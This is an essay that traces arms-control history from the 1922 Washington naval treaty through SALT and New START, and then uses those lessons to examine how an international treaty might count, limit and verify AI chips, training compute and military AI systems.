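According to Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994), the three largest naval powers all wanted to spend less. The navy took the largest share of Japan's budget. American naval experts had hoped for twice Japan's strength in most types of ship but settled for less. The treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3, which also applied to aircraft carriers.

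The negotiators had to define what they were counting, and they defined a capital ship as any warship, other than a carrier, that displaced more than 10,000 tons or had guns larger than 8 inches. They measured displacement with ammunition and stores on board but without fuel, which avoided penalising navies that had to cross oceans. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The British and American navies would become equal only as they replaced old ships. At first Britain kept 22 ships totalling 580,450 tons, and the United States kept 18 totalling 500,650.

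Japan accepted the smallest share of the three partly because the treaty also limited the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. The United States could afford to build far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. It also promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of its Pacific islands, including the Philippines, though Hawaii was exempt. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would therefore have had nowhere nearby to repair its ships.

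The treaty needed no inspectors because, as *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out, capital ships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards where spies could see them. A navy could have hidden a small excess in tonnage, but that would hardly have affected the balance. Attempts to limit armies and air forces failed because civilians could quickly become soldiers and airliners could become bombers. Inspectors might have caught such cheating, but Britain feared they would also discover how few weapons it had, which would have given France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

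### Cruisers and the missing yardstick

The Washington treaty restricted each cruiser, destroyer and submarine to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that it did not limit their number. Navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum tonnage and gun size.

A 1927 conference in Geneva tried and failed to extend the ratio to cruisers. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States had fewer bases and preferred larger ships that could sail further. American admirals also argued that equal navies would not mean equal sea power. According to a history hosted by K-State, they pointed to Britain's worldwide bases and to its merchant fleet, which had five times as many large ships that could be converted to cruisers.

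*Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*, from American Foreign Relations, reports that the American government then promised a "yardstick", a formula for comparing different kinds of cruisers, but never produced one. The London treaty of 1930 set separate totals instead.

| Tons allowed in 1930 | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan's share of the American total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
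| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The American and British cruiser fleets were equal only if a ton of light cruiser was worth about 68 per cent of a ton of heavy cruiser. If it was worth more, Britain had the stronger fleet. The two governments did not have to agree on that figure, because each could believe that its own mix of ships suited it better.

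### Why Japan left

Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in their home waters, according to the blog Naval Gazing (2019), but the Washington treaty allowed them 60. If Japan had 70 ships against 100, the fleets would be equal once the Americans had lost 30 crossing the Pacific, whereas with 60 ships Japan would have to sink 40.

In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington Naval Treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, wrote in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan's basic policy was to end the ratio system and to abolish or drastically limit "aggressive war vessels". A Japanese statement in the newspaper archive Papers Past complained that the inferior ratio damaged national prestige. Japan wanted the same upper limit for everyone. *Full Security*, in Papers Past,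 reports that Japan also argued the treaties no longer kept it safe because warships and aircraft had developed so much since they were signed.

In a text telegraphed by the State Department, Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, asked whether disarmament could rest on "equality of armament rather than on the principle of equality of security". Suppose Japan and the United States each had 500,000 tons, and the United States kept a third of its fleet in the Atlantic. Japan would have 500,000 tons in the Pacific against 333,000 for the United States. Equal fleets would have left Japan stronger where the two were most likely to fight, but Japan had reason to think the existing ratio left it too weak there, so no number could have satisfied both countries.

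The ratio was not Japan's only reason for leaving. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and wanted more freedom to act in Asia. A 1936 treaty cut the maximum size of battleship guns from 16 inches to 14, but the limit would return to 16 if any of the Washington powers had not accepted it by April 1937, according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand. Japan refused, which raised the limit for everyone else. Coe and Vaynman still count the system as a partial success because the powers spent less on large warships for over a decade, though they went on building other weapons.

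### From unequal launchers to equal ceilings

The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 200 missile interceptors each, at two sites, and the 1974 amendment reduced this to 100 at one site. These low limits removed one motive for adding warheads. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for such a treaty: disarmament, stability, and gaining an advantage over the rival. It argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of them at once, which helps explain how Nixon could talk of sufficiency and also bargain hard over relative strength.

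The first SALT agreement, signed the same day, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Coe and Vaynman compare it with the failed American proposal for a freeze in 1964. By 1972 both countries had satellites good enough to count missile silos, so they no longer needed inspectors to do it.

The frozen numbers were unequal, but so was much that the agreement left out. The figures for bombers and warheads are approximate.

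| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile launchers allowed | 1,710 | about 2,350 |
| Heavy bombers, not limited | 450 | 150 |
| Long-range warheads, not limited | 5,700 | 2,500 |

Senator Henry Jackson objected to the launcher figures, and Congress adopted his amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels below the Soviet Union's. His complaint resembled Japan's in 1934, although the United States had more than twice as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Even if the gap in launchers mattered little militarily, a president would have struggled to defend a treaty that seemed to put the United States second.

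President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in November 1974 to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry several independently aimed warheads. At ten warheads each, those 1,320 alone could have carried 13,200. SALT II, signed in 1979, kept the ceilings equal and would have lowered the total to 2,250. The Senate never approved it, though both countries broadly observed its limits until 1986.

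Negotiators favor equal limits because they are easy to explain and neither government has to admit that it accepted less. But equal limits can hide large differences. SALT II let the Soviet Union keep 308 launchers for its heaviest missiles and allowed the United States none. The negotiators argued for years over whether one Soviet bomber, the Backfire, had enough range to count toward the limits. High ceilings let both governments claim equality without giving up much that they wanted.

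New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each under its counting rules. Some experts had advised the Biden administration to use an extension of the treaty to press Russia for wider talks, but it extended the treaty for five years in 2021 without doing so, according to CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's information exchange in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for another year if the United States did too, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without such an agreement.

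China's growing arsenal makes equality harder to define. If each of three countries has 1,550 warheads, each faces a combined 3,100 from the other two. Three countries can't all match the sum of their rivals' forces. They could all have enough to retaliate, but if their governments insist on parity against a possible alliance, no set of ceilings will satisfy them all.

### What an AI treaty could count

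Negotiators who wanted to limit AI would first have to choose a unit to count. The closest thing to a battleship is probably a large data centre, which is expensive, takes time to build and uses a lot of electricity. Hatz found that many proposals treat advanced chips as the equivalent of the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb.

| What to count | Why it may be countable | How a country could gain within the limit |
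|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Few factories make them, and large data centres are hard to hide | Better chips or more efficient algorithms |
| Computing power used for training | Developers can record each training run | Better algorithms, or more computing power when the model is in use |
| Deployed military systems | Drones and vehicles are physical objects | New software in the same machines |

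Algorithms are the biggest difficulty for a limit on computing power. If a treaty allows an amount $C$ and algorithms become $g$ times as efficient each year, the effective computing power after $t$ years is

$$E = C g^t.$$

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed limit permits nine times the effective computing power after two years. The table also uses the higher estimates of 3.5 and 10 that Cunningham and colleagues list.

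| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 243 times |
| 3.5 times | 3.5 times | 12 times | 525 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

At the lowest rate of gain, threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year to keep effective computing power constant. If the true gain was tenfold a year, the same cuts would leave developers with 11 times the intended amount after two years.

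This erosion matters most if the limit is meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous system, and less if the two countries mainly want to preserve their relative positions. When both use the same algorithms, a 5:3 ratio in chips remains a 5:3 ratio in effective computing power. But if the country with fewer chips has algorithms twice as efficient, it leads by 6 to 5. A treaty on chips would therefore make secret algorithms more valuable, much as the limits on tonnage made it worthwhile to design lighter engines and hulls.

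### Seeing enough without revealing too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that most arms control fails because a state has to reveal too much to prove that it is complying. Their model includes a temptation to cheat. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, a state will comply if

$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \geq \lambda G - k.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $G$ is the gain from success, $k$ the cost of trying, and $S$ the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose.

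Suppose $G = 50$, $S = 10$ and $k = 1$. If cheating has a 10 per cent chance of success each period, monitoring has to catch at least a third of unsuccessful attempts. That share rises to 88 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent. Software that a country can copy or retrain quickly would tend to raise $\lambda$, so a treaty on AI would need much better monitoring than one on battleships.

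But better monitoring may also help the inspecting country plan an attack. Suppose that inspectors able to catch more than 60 per cent of attempts would also learn enough to make an attack tempting. Then the first agreement would be possible but the second would not. Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had given up his weapons programmes by 1996, but inspections thorough enough to prove it would have exposed his security arrangements to a government that was trying to overthrow him.

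A secure nuclear force could make an AI treaty easier to monitor by making successful cheating less useful. If $\lambda$ is 20 per cent and the force reduced $G$ from 50 to 20, monitoring would have to catch only about 13 per cent of attempts to cheat.

Technology can sometimes reduce the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, and engineers designed a sensor that could identify a banned missile as it left a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Inspectors could also distinguish two similar types of Soviet missile by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They say AI has no comparable test,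 because researchers still can't draw conclusions from a model's internal workings that other experts would generally accept.

### The dead zone and the cartel

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is an especially hard case in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) and a later chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They assess a technology by how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is built into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. AI's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and it is deeply built into both sectors, which puts it in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. An inspector who examines an AI model's code and training data may learn commercial secrets and military weaknesses, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about a country's tanks and aircraft.

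They therefore reject an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and want leading states and companies to form a cartel that keeps military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips, or develop them on separate networks. They could refuse military AI to countries that broke the rules. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to important markets.

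Their precedent is the long-range rocket. Early missiles and space launchers looked much alike, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept many missiles in hardened silos and launched satellites from above-ground pads. This difference later made missiles easier to count, though the superpowers had not made those choices for that purpose.

The plan's weakness is that a watermark identifies only systems whose owners have chosen to mark them. A cheating country could put an unmarked civilian model into a drone, and its rivals would have to examine the software to find out. The cartel's audits would then raise the same problem the plan was meant to avoid. The proposal would work better for special hardware, which is harder to disguise, but civilian chips can also do a lot of military work.

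Counting chips may avoid part of the dead zone, because an inspector can count them without reading the code they run. But a strict limit would restrict a large commercial industry, and China would have to decide whether to accept a smaller share than the United States. If the two agreed on equal limits instead, the United States would have to give up its lead in computing power.

### Calls to slow down

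In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged to do the same.

Outside evaluators could reduce the conflict between monitoring and secrecy. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust evaluators chosen by American companies. Amodei's evaluators might help American companies slow down together, but an agreement with China would need evaluators both governments accept.

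The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubts that hostile governments will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and warns that the US government tends to overlook violations to keep an agreement alive. The Washington Naval Treaty is evidence against the first claim, since the powers limited the ships by which they measured naval strength. Japan's later withdrawal supports a weaker claim, that governments will leave a treaty once its limits obstruct something they want more. Boudreaux and colleagues, reviewed by Hatz, think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability in AI would mean.

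President Trump first responded to the calls for restraint by rejecting guardrails. By 14 September, Axios reported, he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court, according to NDTV Profit. The American dialogue with China, announced on 25 September, covers risks and incidents. Neither arrangement limits chips, training or the number of military AI systems.
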